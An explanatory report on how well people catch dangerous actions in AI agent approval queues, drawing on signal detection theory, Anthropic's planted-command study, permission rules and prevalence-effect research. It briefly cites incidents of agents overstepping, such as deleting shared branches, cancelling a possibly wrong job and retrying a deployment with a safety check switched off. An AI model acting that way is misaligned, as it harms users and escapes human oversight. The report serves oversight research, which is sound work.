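# Reviewer attention in AI approval queues that mix routine notices with decisions

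## What is an AI approval queue, and what can a reviewer get wrong in it?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages or moving money. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many agent systems wait for a person's approval before carrying one out. An action that is ready but not yet carried out is called a staged action. An approval queue is the stream of items the system shows the reviewer, either as a list or as prompts one after another. It often also includes status messages, such as notices that a task has finished or a login has worked. A few of the staged actions should not go ahead. This report is about how likely the reviewer is to catch them, given everything else in the queue.

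The reviewer is often the person who set the agent to work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that someone who wants a task finished must also judge whether each step is safe, and ends up approving prompt after prompt so that the agent can continue. Wanting the task finished gives this reviewer a reason to approve an action that is unrelated to the action itself.

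### How a staged action reaches a person

One example is Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that reads and edits files and runs commands in a programmer's project. Its permission mode setting determines which of these actions go ahead without a person's approval. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Recent versions start terminal sessions in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the person, so users who want Manual mode now have to select it.

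Suppose the agent has changed some code and now needs to run the project's tests with `npm test`. Claude Code first checks the command against the user's permission rules. A matching "deny" rule blocks it, and a matching "allow" rule lets it run without a prompt. Most commands that only read, such as listing a folder or searching a file, run without a prompt even if no rule allows them. Otherwise, the agent stops and a prompt appears. The example prompt in Anthropic's permissions guide has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, a line stating that the command requires approval, and four possible answers.

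A plain "Yes" runs the command once. "Yes, and don't ask again" also saves a rule that lets matching commands in the same project run without a prompt, including in later sessions. Another answer approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. "No" blocks the command. If the reviewer adds a comment to the refusal, Claude Code passes it to the agent as the reason, and the agent keeps working. Without a comment, the agent's turn ends.

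One keystroke can therefore decide much more than the action on display. A reviewer who chooses "Don't ask again" is also deciding about future commands that nobody has seen yet, and those commands will skip the queue.

Ignoring the prompt is a fourth kind of response, and here it amounts to postponement. Claude Code has a screen called agent view that lists sessions running in the background. A session with an unanswered prompt simply waits, and Anthropic describes a line such as "waiting 3m" that shows for how long. Typing a reply from the list does not answer a permission prompt; the reviewer has to open the session and deal with it there. The cost of neglect is stalled work. (A system that took silence for consent after some delay would be a very different thing, because every unread item would then go through.)

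### Notices, decision items and targets

Agent view also mixes status updates with requests for decisions. It lists sessions that need input first, but in the same view as sessions that are still working or have finished. While it is open, Claude Code sends a notification when a background session starts to need input, finishes or fails. Users can attach a script to these notifications, for instance to show a desktop alert. According to Anthropic's guide to these scripts, the script runs for every type of notification unless the user sets a filter, so the same alert may mean that the agent is waiting for permission or that a login succeeded.

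A routine notice is an item that reports status and needs no decision. A decision item requires the reviewer to approve, refuse or change a staged action. A target is a decision item that the reviewer should refuse or change.

Software can usually distinguish a notice from a decision item by whether the system that produced it is waiting for an answer. Distinguishing a target from a harmless decision item is much harder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several cases adapted from the company's log of incidents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to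 delete it, though it could have been someone else's. In a third case, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with the check switched off.

None of these commands would look strange in a prompt. Deleting a branch is ordinary work, and the same command can be right or wrong depending on what the user asked for and who else relies on the branch. Much of what the reviewer needs to know is therefore not in the prompt. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Sterz, 2026), a framework for human oversight, makes the general point that monitoring performance suffers when the relevant cues are hidden, late or scattered across systems.

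The arithmetic from here on uses one invented queue, which delivers 200 items a day to one reviewer. Of these, 180 are routine notices and 20 are decision items, and 2 of the decision items are targets. The numbers were chosen for easy calculation and are not estimates of how often real agents go wrong.

Of the 200 items in this queue, 20 (10%) are decision items, and 2 of those 20 (also 10%) are targets. Prevalence, the share of items in a stream that are targets, is therefore 1% for the whole queue and 10% for the decision items alone. Moving the notices to another screen would raise the prevalence in the remaining queue from 1% to 10% without changing the agent's conduct. Standing "allow" rules can change the prevalence among the decision items themselves. If they removed 10 of the 18 harmless decision items, that prevalence would rise from 10% to 20% (2 of 10). A reviewer may not respond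 to both changes in the same way, so they are worth considering separately.

### The four outcomes of a review

For each decision item, the reviewer either stops the action, by refusing or changing it, or lets it through. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer refuses or changes the action | Reviewer approves the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** (2 a day) | Hit | Miss |
| **Harmless decision item** (18 a day) | False alarm | Correct approval |

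The two errors rarely do equal harm. A false alarm delays the agent while it tries another way, or makes the user restart it, but a miss may result in the branch being deleted. The 180 notices don't belong in the table because there is nothing in them to refuse. A reviewer who glances at one and moves on has handled it correctly.

A reviewer who approves everything that day would make 18 correct approvals and 2 misses, with no hits or false alarms. That is 90% accuracy on the 20 decisions, even though the reviewer missed every target. Counting the 180 notices, which require no judgment, as correctly handled raises the accuracy to 99%, or 198 of 200 items.

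A second reviewer catches one of the two targets and wrongly refuses one harmless action. With one miss and one false alarm, this reviewer also scores 198 of 200. A third catches both targets but wrongly refuses three harmless actions, and scores 197. The third reviewer has the lowest score, but most people protecting a production database would prefer that reviewer.

### Sensitivity and criterion

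Psychologists developed signal detection theory to deal with the same difficulty in people listening for faint tones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI systems. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) is the standard account of the arithmetic. It assumes that each item produces some value on a scale inside the observer's head. For a reviewer of staged actions, the scale would be how wrong the action looks. Targets look worse than harmless items on average, but the two distributions overlap, so some harmless commands look alarming and some targets look fine. The reviewer refuses any action whose value passes a cut-off.

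Two separate things then determine the results. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the neutral point where the two curves cross. If H is the hit rate (hits divided by targets) and F the false-alarm rate (false alarms divided by harmless items), then

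d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z is the inverse normal function, which turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell targets from harmless items at all. A positive c means a leaning toward approval, and a negative c a leaning toward refusal.

The second reviewer above, with one hit and one false alarm, has H = 1/2 and F = 1/18, or about 0.056. Since z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.056) ≈ −1.59, d′ is 1.59 and c is 0.80. This reviewer can therefore tell the two kinds of action apart but is markedly reluctant to refuse. The score of 198 did not show either of these. The denominator of F should include only harmless items that the reviewer could have refused. If an analyst also counted the 180 notices, F would fall to 1/198 and d′ would rise by almost a full unit, to 2.57.

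One day is too short for a reliable measurement, because with two targets the hit rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. Over fifty days the queue has 100 targets and 900 harmless decision items, which is enough to compare three hypothetical reviewers.

| Reviewer | Targets caught (of 100) | Harmless actions refused (of 900) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 18 | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| B | 85 | 137 | 2.06 | 0.00 |
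| C | 50 | 144 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

A and B can tell targets from harmless actions equally well, but B needs less evidence before refusing, so B catches 35 more targets and raises 119 more false alarms. A and C have the same miss rate but need different help. A could catch more targets by refusing more readily. If C did the same, false alarms would increase much faster, and C mostly needs a better view of what the actions would do. This difference matters for any remedy and for reading the older research on rare targets, much of which concerns whether rarity changes the criterion or the sensitivity.

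In practice, at least in machines, a reviewer can become more likely to reject recommendations without getting better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models accept or reject another model's recommendations. Each recommendation came with an account of how that model had checked it, and the researchers varied the amount of detail. The reviewing models caught nearly all the planted errors at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

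The formulas rest on assumptions that an approval queue may not meet. Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is independent of the criterion only if both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation, and that yes-or-no answers cannot be used to test this. Targets in an agent's queue probably vary more than harmless items do, since they range from a wiped disk to a slightly wrong job name. The formulas also fail when H or F is 0 or 1, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. For the reviewer who approves everything, both H and F are 0, and most researchers then set d′ to 0. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of items of each kind. Applied to a single day of the example queue, it would give that reviewer a d′ of about 0.97, solely because there are 2 targets and 18 harmless items.

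### Why an approval rate is not enough

An operator can get the approval rate, the share of decision items that the reviewer approves, directly from the logs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and interprets this high rate as a sign that many of them click without reading. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone cannot establish it.

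In the example queue, a perfect reviewer refuses the 2 targets and approves the other 18 decision items, an approval rate of 90%. A reviewer who refuses 2 harmless actions and approves both targets has the same rate. So does a reviewer who refuses 2 decision items at random each day, which will catch a target about once every five days.

To interpret an approval rate, you need to know how many items were targets, meaning actions the reviewer should have stopped. A reviewer who approves 97% of 1,000 decision items has refused 30. If 100 of the items were targets, at least 70 targets got through, however well the reviewer chose. If only 10 were targets, the 30 refusals could include all of them. The logs record what the reviewer did with each action but not which actions were targets, so someone has to go back through the approved ones to find the misses.

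## How often do people miss a dangerous action among routine approvals?

In 2026, Anthropic showed 1,053 people a command that it describes as clearly dangerous, and 910 of them (86%) approved it. Researchers can use a known target like this to count misses without going back through old approvals, which is slow and requires judging each action again.

### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

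Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, is 11.6% to 15.8%.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic reported the two totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the remaining cells were calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
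|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers would have caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier stopped alone. Whatever led the classifier to allow some commands may also have led people to approve them.

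Anthropic did not report how many different commands it used. If it used ten commands equally often, a single command that the classifier always allowed would account for about 105 of the classifier's 116 misses. Both the classifier's 89% score and the overlap between the two sets of misses would then depend on very few separate judgments.

### Would developers do as badly on their own projects?

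The testers had nothing to lose, while a programmer whose own database is at risk has a reason to read the prompt. This alone could make the 13.6% figure too low for real work. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic calls the participants professional testers in its text and developers in a chart caption, and gives no figures on their programming experience. Some may have read the command without understanding that it was dangerous, and a better view of its effects would help them more than a shorter queue.

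The planted command was probably easier to catch than many real dangerous actions. It was obviously dangerous, and it replaced a prompt that belonged to the task, so a tester who was following the work could also notice that it was out of place. The incidents in Anthropic's own log, such as deleting the wrong set of branches, had neither of these signs, so reviewers could well miss more of them.

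Each tester also saw only one target, so the 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt and the others read none, or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. An employer would want to know which, because the first calls for choosing reviewers differently and the second for changing what they review.

A larger gap is the missing false-alarm rate. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so nobody can work out their sensitivity or criterion. Suppose they refused 1% of harmless prompts. Their d′ would be about 1.2, which means they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones moderately well but very rarely acted on it. If they refused 3%, d′ would be about 0.8. If they refused 13.6%, it would be zero, and the 143 refusals would be no better than random clicking. The last case seems unlikely, but the published figures don't exclude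 it. The same omission affects the classifier, since a program that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test. (In an earlier test on its employees' ordinary work, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so it does not in fact do that.)

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the comparison in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Writing the next day, the software developer Simon Willison found the human result easy to believe and called confirmation fatigue real. He was more guarded about the results on prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads) and asked for independent confirmation. Independent confirmation of the human comparison would be useful too. Still, the gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss. If real developers caught dangerous commands three times as often as these testers, they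 would still miss more than half.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers use. This makes sense only if people who know the stakes review far better than the testers did. They may, but the experiment included no such reviewers.

### The fall from 17% to 5%

Testers who encountered the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people do worse as sessions get longer.

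Whether the fall can be attributed to what happened earlier in the session depends on how the researchers chose the moment for the swap. Anthropic says only that the swap came "partway through" the session and does not mention randomization. If the researchers randomly assigned each tester a position for the swap, and every tester reached it, the early and late groups should have been alike in other respects, and the fall would be an effect of what happened in between. Otherwise, the groups may have contained different kinds of people, which could also explain the fall.

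The published refusal rates, 17% for the early group and 5% for the late group, could arise without any decline in attention. For example, careful testers might refuse the dangerous command 20% of the time and hurried ones 5%, with neither rate changing during a session. Hurried testers get through more prompts. If four-fifths of the early group are careful testers, that group refuses 17% of the time (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5%). If only hurried testers reach the fiftieth prompt, the late group refuses 5% of the time.

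The classifier's block rate stayed flat across session lengths, which suggests that the late commands were not harder to recognize than the early ones. The gap in refusals is more likely to reflect the mix of testers or a real change in the testers. Anthropic did not give the group sizes, but sampling error would have to be large to produce the whole gap. If the late group had 100 testers and 5 refused, for example, the 95% interval would be about 2% to 11%, still well below 17%. Late refusals were therefore probably rarer, but it is unclear whether tiredness or habituation was the cause.

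### An experiment that counted false alarms

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people approve harmful actions and how often they deny harmless ones. In the study, 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media each approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an agent, six harmless and six harmful. Many of the harmful actions looked fine in isolation. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`, and the request doesn't show that the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

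Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. The first showed a short description of the action, much like an ordinary permission prompt. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth showed the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequence of the action. For example, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The d′ and c values below come from the pooled counts.

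| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions refused | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Instructions and log added | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

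With more information, the volunteers got better at telling the two kinds of action apart and became more willing to refuse. It is uncertain whether moving from the third screen to the fourth reduced unsafe approvals. After statistical adjustment, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

People using the ordinary prompt missed 55% of the unsafe actions, well below the 86% in Anthropic's study, even though many of the actions were harder to recognize. But half of the actions they saw were unsafe, and they made only 12 decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 7 of 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people approving each action separately let through about 40% of those seven. Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers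 who rarely see violations may behave differently, and recommend that future studies vary how common violations are.

Even with the best screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of unsafe actions. They had no other work to do and typically spent half a minute on a decision, so inattention is unlikely to explain all of those misses. For violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 with the third screen and 7 of 30 with the fourth.

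### Approval rates in everyday use

Outside experiments, the most direct evidence is what users click. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. The people answering prompts had probably changed in those five months, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that users became more careless. Anthropic introduced auto mode on March 24 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and by July every user could switch to it. The figure excluded the decisions of those who switched. Better models may also have proposed fewer actions worth refusing.

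Many actions never reach a prompt. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. Nearly half of active users had let the agent run more or less any command without asking if the figures cover all active users, and about a quarter had if they cover only those with a rule.

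Users also turn prompts off more directly. In the same data, 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. An approval rate covers only the remaining prompts. If an existing rule lets an agent delete a database without a prompt, the logs contain no approval to examine, and the miss doesn't affect the 97% approval rate.

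People seem to review fewer actions individually as they gain experience, though they don't stop supervising entirely. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Anthropic data showing that new users let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Interrupting can work when a mistake unfolds over several minutes, but it is too late once a command has wiped a disk in one second.

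### Why users reject plans and approve commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users review plans more carefully. That may well be true, but the rates could differ this much even if users were equally careful with both.

Suppose a reviewer refuses 80% of the items that deserve it and 1% of those that don't. The reviewer would reject 39% of plans if 48% of them deserved refusal, but only 3% of commands if 2.5% of them did. These numbers are invented, but it is plausible that plans deserve refusal much more often than commands. A plan can misunderstand the request, take a poor approach or do too much, and users may reject it because they have thought of something better. Most commands are small steps in work the user has already agreed to.

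Users also lose little by refusing a plan, because the agent hasn't built anything yet and a rejection is a normal way to ask for another draft. Refusing a command interrupts work in progress, and the user may then have to find another way to finish it. Plans are written in ordinary language and describe intended work that the user knows about, while the purpose of a command may be unclear to anyone who doesn't know the tool.

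Some evidence suggests that people who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions the same way. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than others. One possible reason is that heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more prompts, but a one-time survey can't establish this.

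Programmers can also miss flaws when they review finished code carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers tasks to complete with a coding agent that sometimes produced flawed code. Participants readily found flaws that made a check fail, but they often missed flaws in code that passed the available checks, and remained confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the flaw, and others misread evidence of it. A dangerous command in a permission prompt is closer to a flaw that passes the checks, because nothing has failed yet when the reviewer sees it.

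### Reports of damaged files

Real accidents show where approval fails, though not how often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. In 158 reports, an agent had done confirmed harm. The others described working attacks or weaknesses that could lead to harm.

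The researchers counted user review as a cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval ("YOLO mode"). In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. These add up to 111, so six reports involved both.

Unlike Anthropic's testers, the people in these 80 cases did not look at a target and approve it, because no prompt appeared. Zhong and colleagues argue that people accept the risk of working without prompts because the alternative is answering hundreds of them in a session. If so, the number of prompts affected people's choices before the harmful action came up, and an experiment that keeps every participant in the approval queue would never detect that effect.

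The 31 cases are closer to the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine because programmers often run files with that name, but approving it permits whatever the file contains. In another example, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace one word in one file, and Codex requested approval for a line that chained together a check, an edit and a search. The user could also choose never to be asked again about the command that edits files in place.

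Nobody can calculate a miss rate from these numbers, because the collection leaves out approvals that went well and dangerous actions that users refused. People also post about dramatic losses more than small ones, and they can't report damage they haven't noticed. Among the reports where the user's awareness was known, 83% of users had noticed the damage at once. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output.

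### What practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, conducted 18 interviews with software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some said they look at only part of the request, such as the file it names (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). A third said they had become less careful over time.

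The interviews suggest why. One participant said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool, and a third often approved requests without much thought because a deadline was close. A participant who did read and decide on each request found it exhausting.

Nearly half of the surveyed practitioners said they read carefully, which looks high next to the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment. Both figures could be accurate, since the two groups are different and practitioners have their own projects to protect. But people tend to overestimate how careful they are, and the survey's volunteers came from professional networks and online communities, so they may care about permissions more than most.

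The survey answers about risk are harder to reconcile with the experiment. In the survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 63.6% said the same about unexpected requests. A dangerous command swapped into an ordinary session should have been unexpected, yet 86% of the testers approved it. Perhaps the testers cared less than the survey respondents did. Or people may look more closely only after noticing that a request is unusual, which someone who skims may not do. In that case, practitioners could check alarming requests as carefully as they report and still approve many that they never recognized as alarming.

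### Physicians and drafts with planted errors

Physicians, who have more training and a clearer duty to read, also miss errors in AI-written drafts. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave primary care physicians AI-written draft replies to patients' messages, some with planted errors. The physicians could edit each draft before sending it, but on average they missed two-thirds of the erroneous ones, according to PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

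According to a second summary, by the medical reference service Epocrates, 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with a given error, which fits the two-thirds average if about 20 took part. Some drafts contained false statements and others left out something important. In discussing the study, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught the omissions about as often as the objective errors.

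The physicians' miss rate of about 67% is lower than the 86% among Anthropic's testers, but the ranking means little because there were so few physicians and the work was so different. The physicians should have had an advantage because each saw several errors rather than a single dangerous command, the drafts were in plain language about their own field, and a reply to a patient normally goes out in the physician's name. But an error in a fluent paragraph may be subtler than a command chosen to be clearly dangerous, and a physician has to find and correct the faulty sentence rather than just press "No".

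The physicians could also edit a draft and still miss its error, a kind of failure that a yes-or-no prompt does not allow. They missed about two-thirds of the errors but sent only 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, so they must have edited others, perhaps a quarter of the erroneous drafts, and left the error in place. An operator who treated every edited item in an approval queue as a caught target would count those misses as successes.

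## Why do people miss rare targets more often than common ones?

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Psychologists have studied rarity more or less by itself, mostly by having people look for weapons or tools in cluttered pictures and changing how often one appears. People also approved a larger share of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study (86%), where each tester saw only one, than of the unsafe actions in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues (55%), where half of the actions were unsafe. But the two studies differed in too many other ways to attribute the gap to rarity.

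### Tools among toys

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported the founding experiment in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Their participants searched displays that somewhat resembled airport baggage scans. When half of the displays contained a target, participants missed 7% of the targets. When only one display in a hundred contained one, they missed 30%, as Fleck and Mitroff recount in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007).

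Fleck and Mitroff then ran their own version. Observers looked at arrays of 3 to 18 gray, slightly blurred objects, such as toys, fruit, clothing and birds. They pressed one key if they saw a tool and another if they did not. Each person judged 1,400 arrays in about 80 minutes. The table gives the results for the ten observers who could not change an answer, with d′ and c calculated from the group averages.

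| Arrays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 |

Sensitivity hardly moved, while the criterion more than doubled, so misses rose as false alarms fell.

Most other experiments have had similar results. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition where about half of the displays had targets and one where 30% or fewer did. The criterion was stricter in the rare-target condition by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1), which is a very large effect for psychology. The average change in sensitivity was 0.13, with an interval that included zero. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably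 from novices.

The average of 1.8 is probably too high. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are the more likely cause. They were also able to analyze fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because the others lacked the necessary data. Neither problem casts much doubt on the direction of the effect.

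### Rare kinds of target

An approval queue contains many kinds of targets, some far rarer than others. The best evidence on how often people miss the rare kinds comes from Airport Scanner, a phone game where players look for banned items in simulated X-rays of carry-on bags. Mitroff and Biggs obtained anonymous data on about 200 million searches. Of the 78 banned items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these only 27% of the time, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science (APS). They spotted items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases.

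Mitroff and Biggs found in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014) that the logarithm of an item's frequency accounts for about 92% of the variation in detection between items. On a logarithmic curve, every tenfold drop in frequency lowers detection by the same number of percentage points, so a fall from 1% to 0.1% would lower it as much as a fall from 10% to 1%.

These figures compare different objects, though, and some of the rare ones may also have been harder to recognize. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which people searched for several targets at once. It found the same gradation, with people responding more slowly to the less common targets and missing them more often.

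In the earlier example queue, 10% of decision items are targets, so over fifty days a reviewer sees 1,000 decision items and 100 targets. If one of those targets is an attempt to delete a shared backup, that kind of action has a frequency of 0.1%, which would put it among the items that players of the game usually missed. A reviewer could catch most of the misnamed jobs and still miss the attempt to delete the backup.

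Reviewers may not keep a separate criterion for each kind of action, since permission prompts look much alike. Son, Park and Hyun (2016), in *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, had people alternate between two searches and changed how often targets appeared in one of them. The change also affected performance in the other search, but only when the items looked similar.

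### Radiologists, airport officers and email

Radiologists, unlike students looking for hammers, have good reason to care about missing a target. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the daily reading of a hospital's breast screening service. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, and each test case went to one of them. The extra cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognizing one as a test. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where the prevalence was 50%.

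The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Difficult images alone can't explain the difference, because all six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

This comparison isolates prevalence less well than the ones with tools and toys, because the laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too. The radiologists also flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so something besides a stricter criterion may have made the clinical readings worse. But the difference in false alarms was small enough to be chance, so the d′ values are uncertain too. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since radiologists should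 try harder for patients they believe to be real.

Airport officers show a similar pattern. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) gave newly trained officers five sets of X-rayed bags. Guns, knives and bombs were rare in every set except the fourth. The officers detected a larger share of the threats in that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because the fourth set came late. Still, the carry-over has encouraged researchers to try bursts of frequent targets as a remedy.

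The people in these studies were looking at pictures, while a reviewer of staged actions mostly reads text. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) comes closest to that work. Participants did a simulated clerical job that involved 300 emails, some with sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages (3, 15 or 60 per person). Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed, and accuracy declined along the same kind of logarithmic curve as in the phone game. With three attacks, one person's miss rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the finding depends on the comparison between groups. It suggests that the effect isn't limited to shapes in a cluttered picture. Sawyer and Hancock also describe a "prevalence paradox", in which software that removes most of the attacks makes the person more likely to miss those that remain.

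### Stopping early and demanding more evidence

A searcher can miss a target by never looking at it, or by looking at it and deciding that it is something else. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that rarity makes both errors more likely by changing two separate thresholds. When targets are rare, people need more evidence before calling an object a target, and they spend less time searching before answering "no target".

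Eye-tracking studies support both parts of this account. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on X-ray baggage, reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each display as targets become rarer. Collins and Schmidt (2026) note in *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion* that people also fail to recognize rare targets they have looked at directly. Peltier and Becker (2016) estimated that when 10% of displays contained a target, people had never looked at the target in about three-quarters of the misses.

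The criterion c, calculated from hits and false alarms, can't distinguish stopping a search early from requiring stronger evidence to report a target. A person who stops early finds fewer targets but also has fewer chances to mistake a harmless object for one. Hits and false alarms both fall, so c comes out stricter even if the person's standard of evidence has not changed.

The distinction applies fairly well to permission prompts. A coding agent may ask to run a command that combines a check, an edit and a deletion. A reviewer who reads only as far as the check and clicks "Yes" has stopped early. Another reads the whole command, notices the deletion and decides that the user probably wanted it. Both approvals look the same in the log, but a shorter command would help only the first reviewer. Response times may help tell the two apart, since people in search experiments answer "no target"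 faster when targets are rare. If approvals get faster over the weeks while commands stay the same length, early stopping is a likely cause.

### Did people just press the wrong key?

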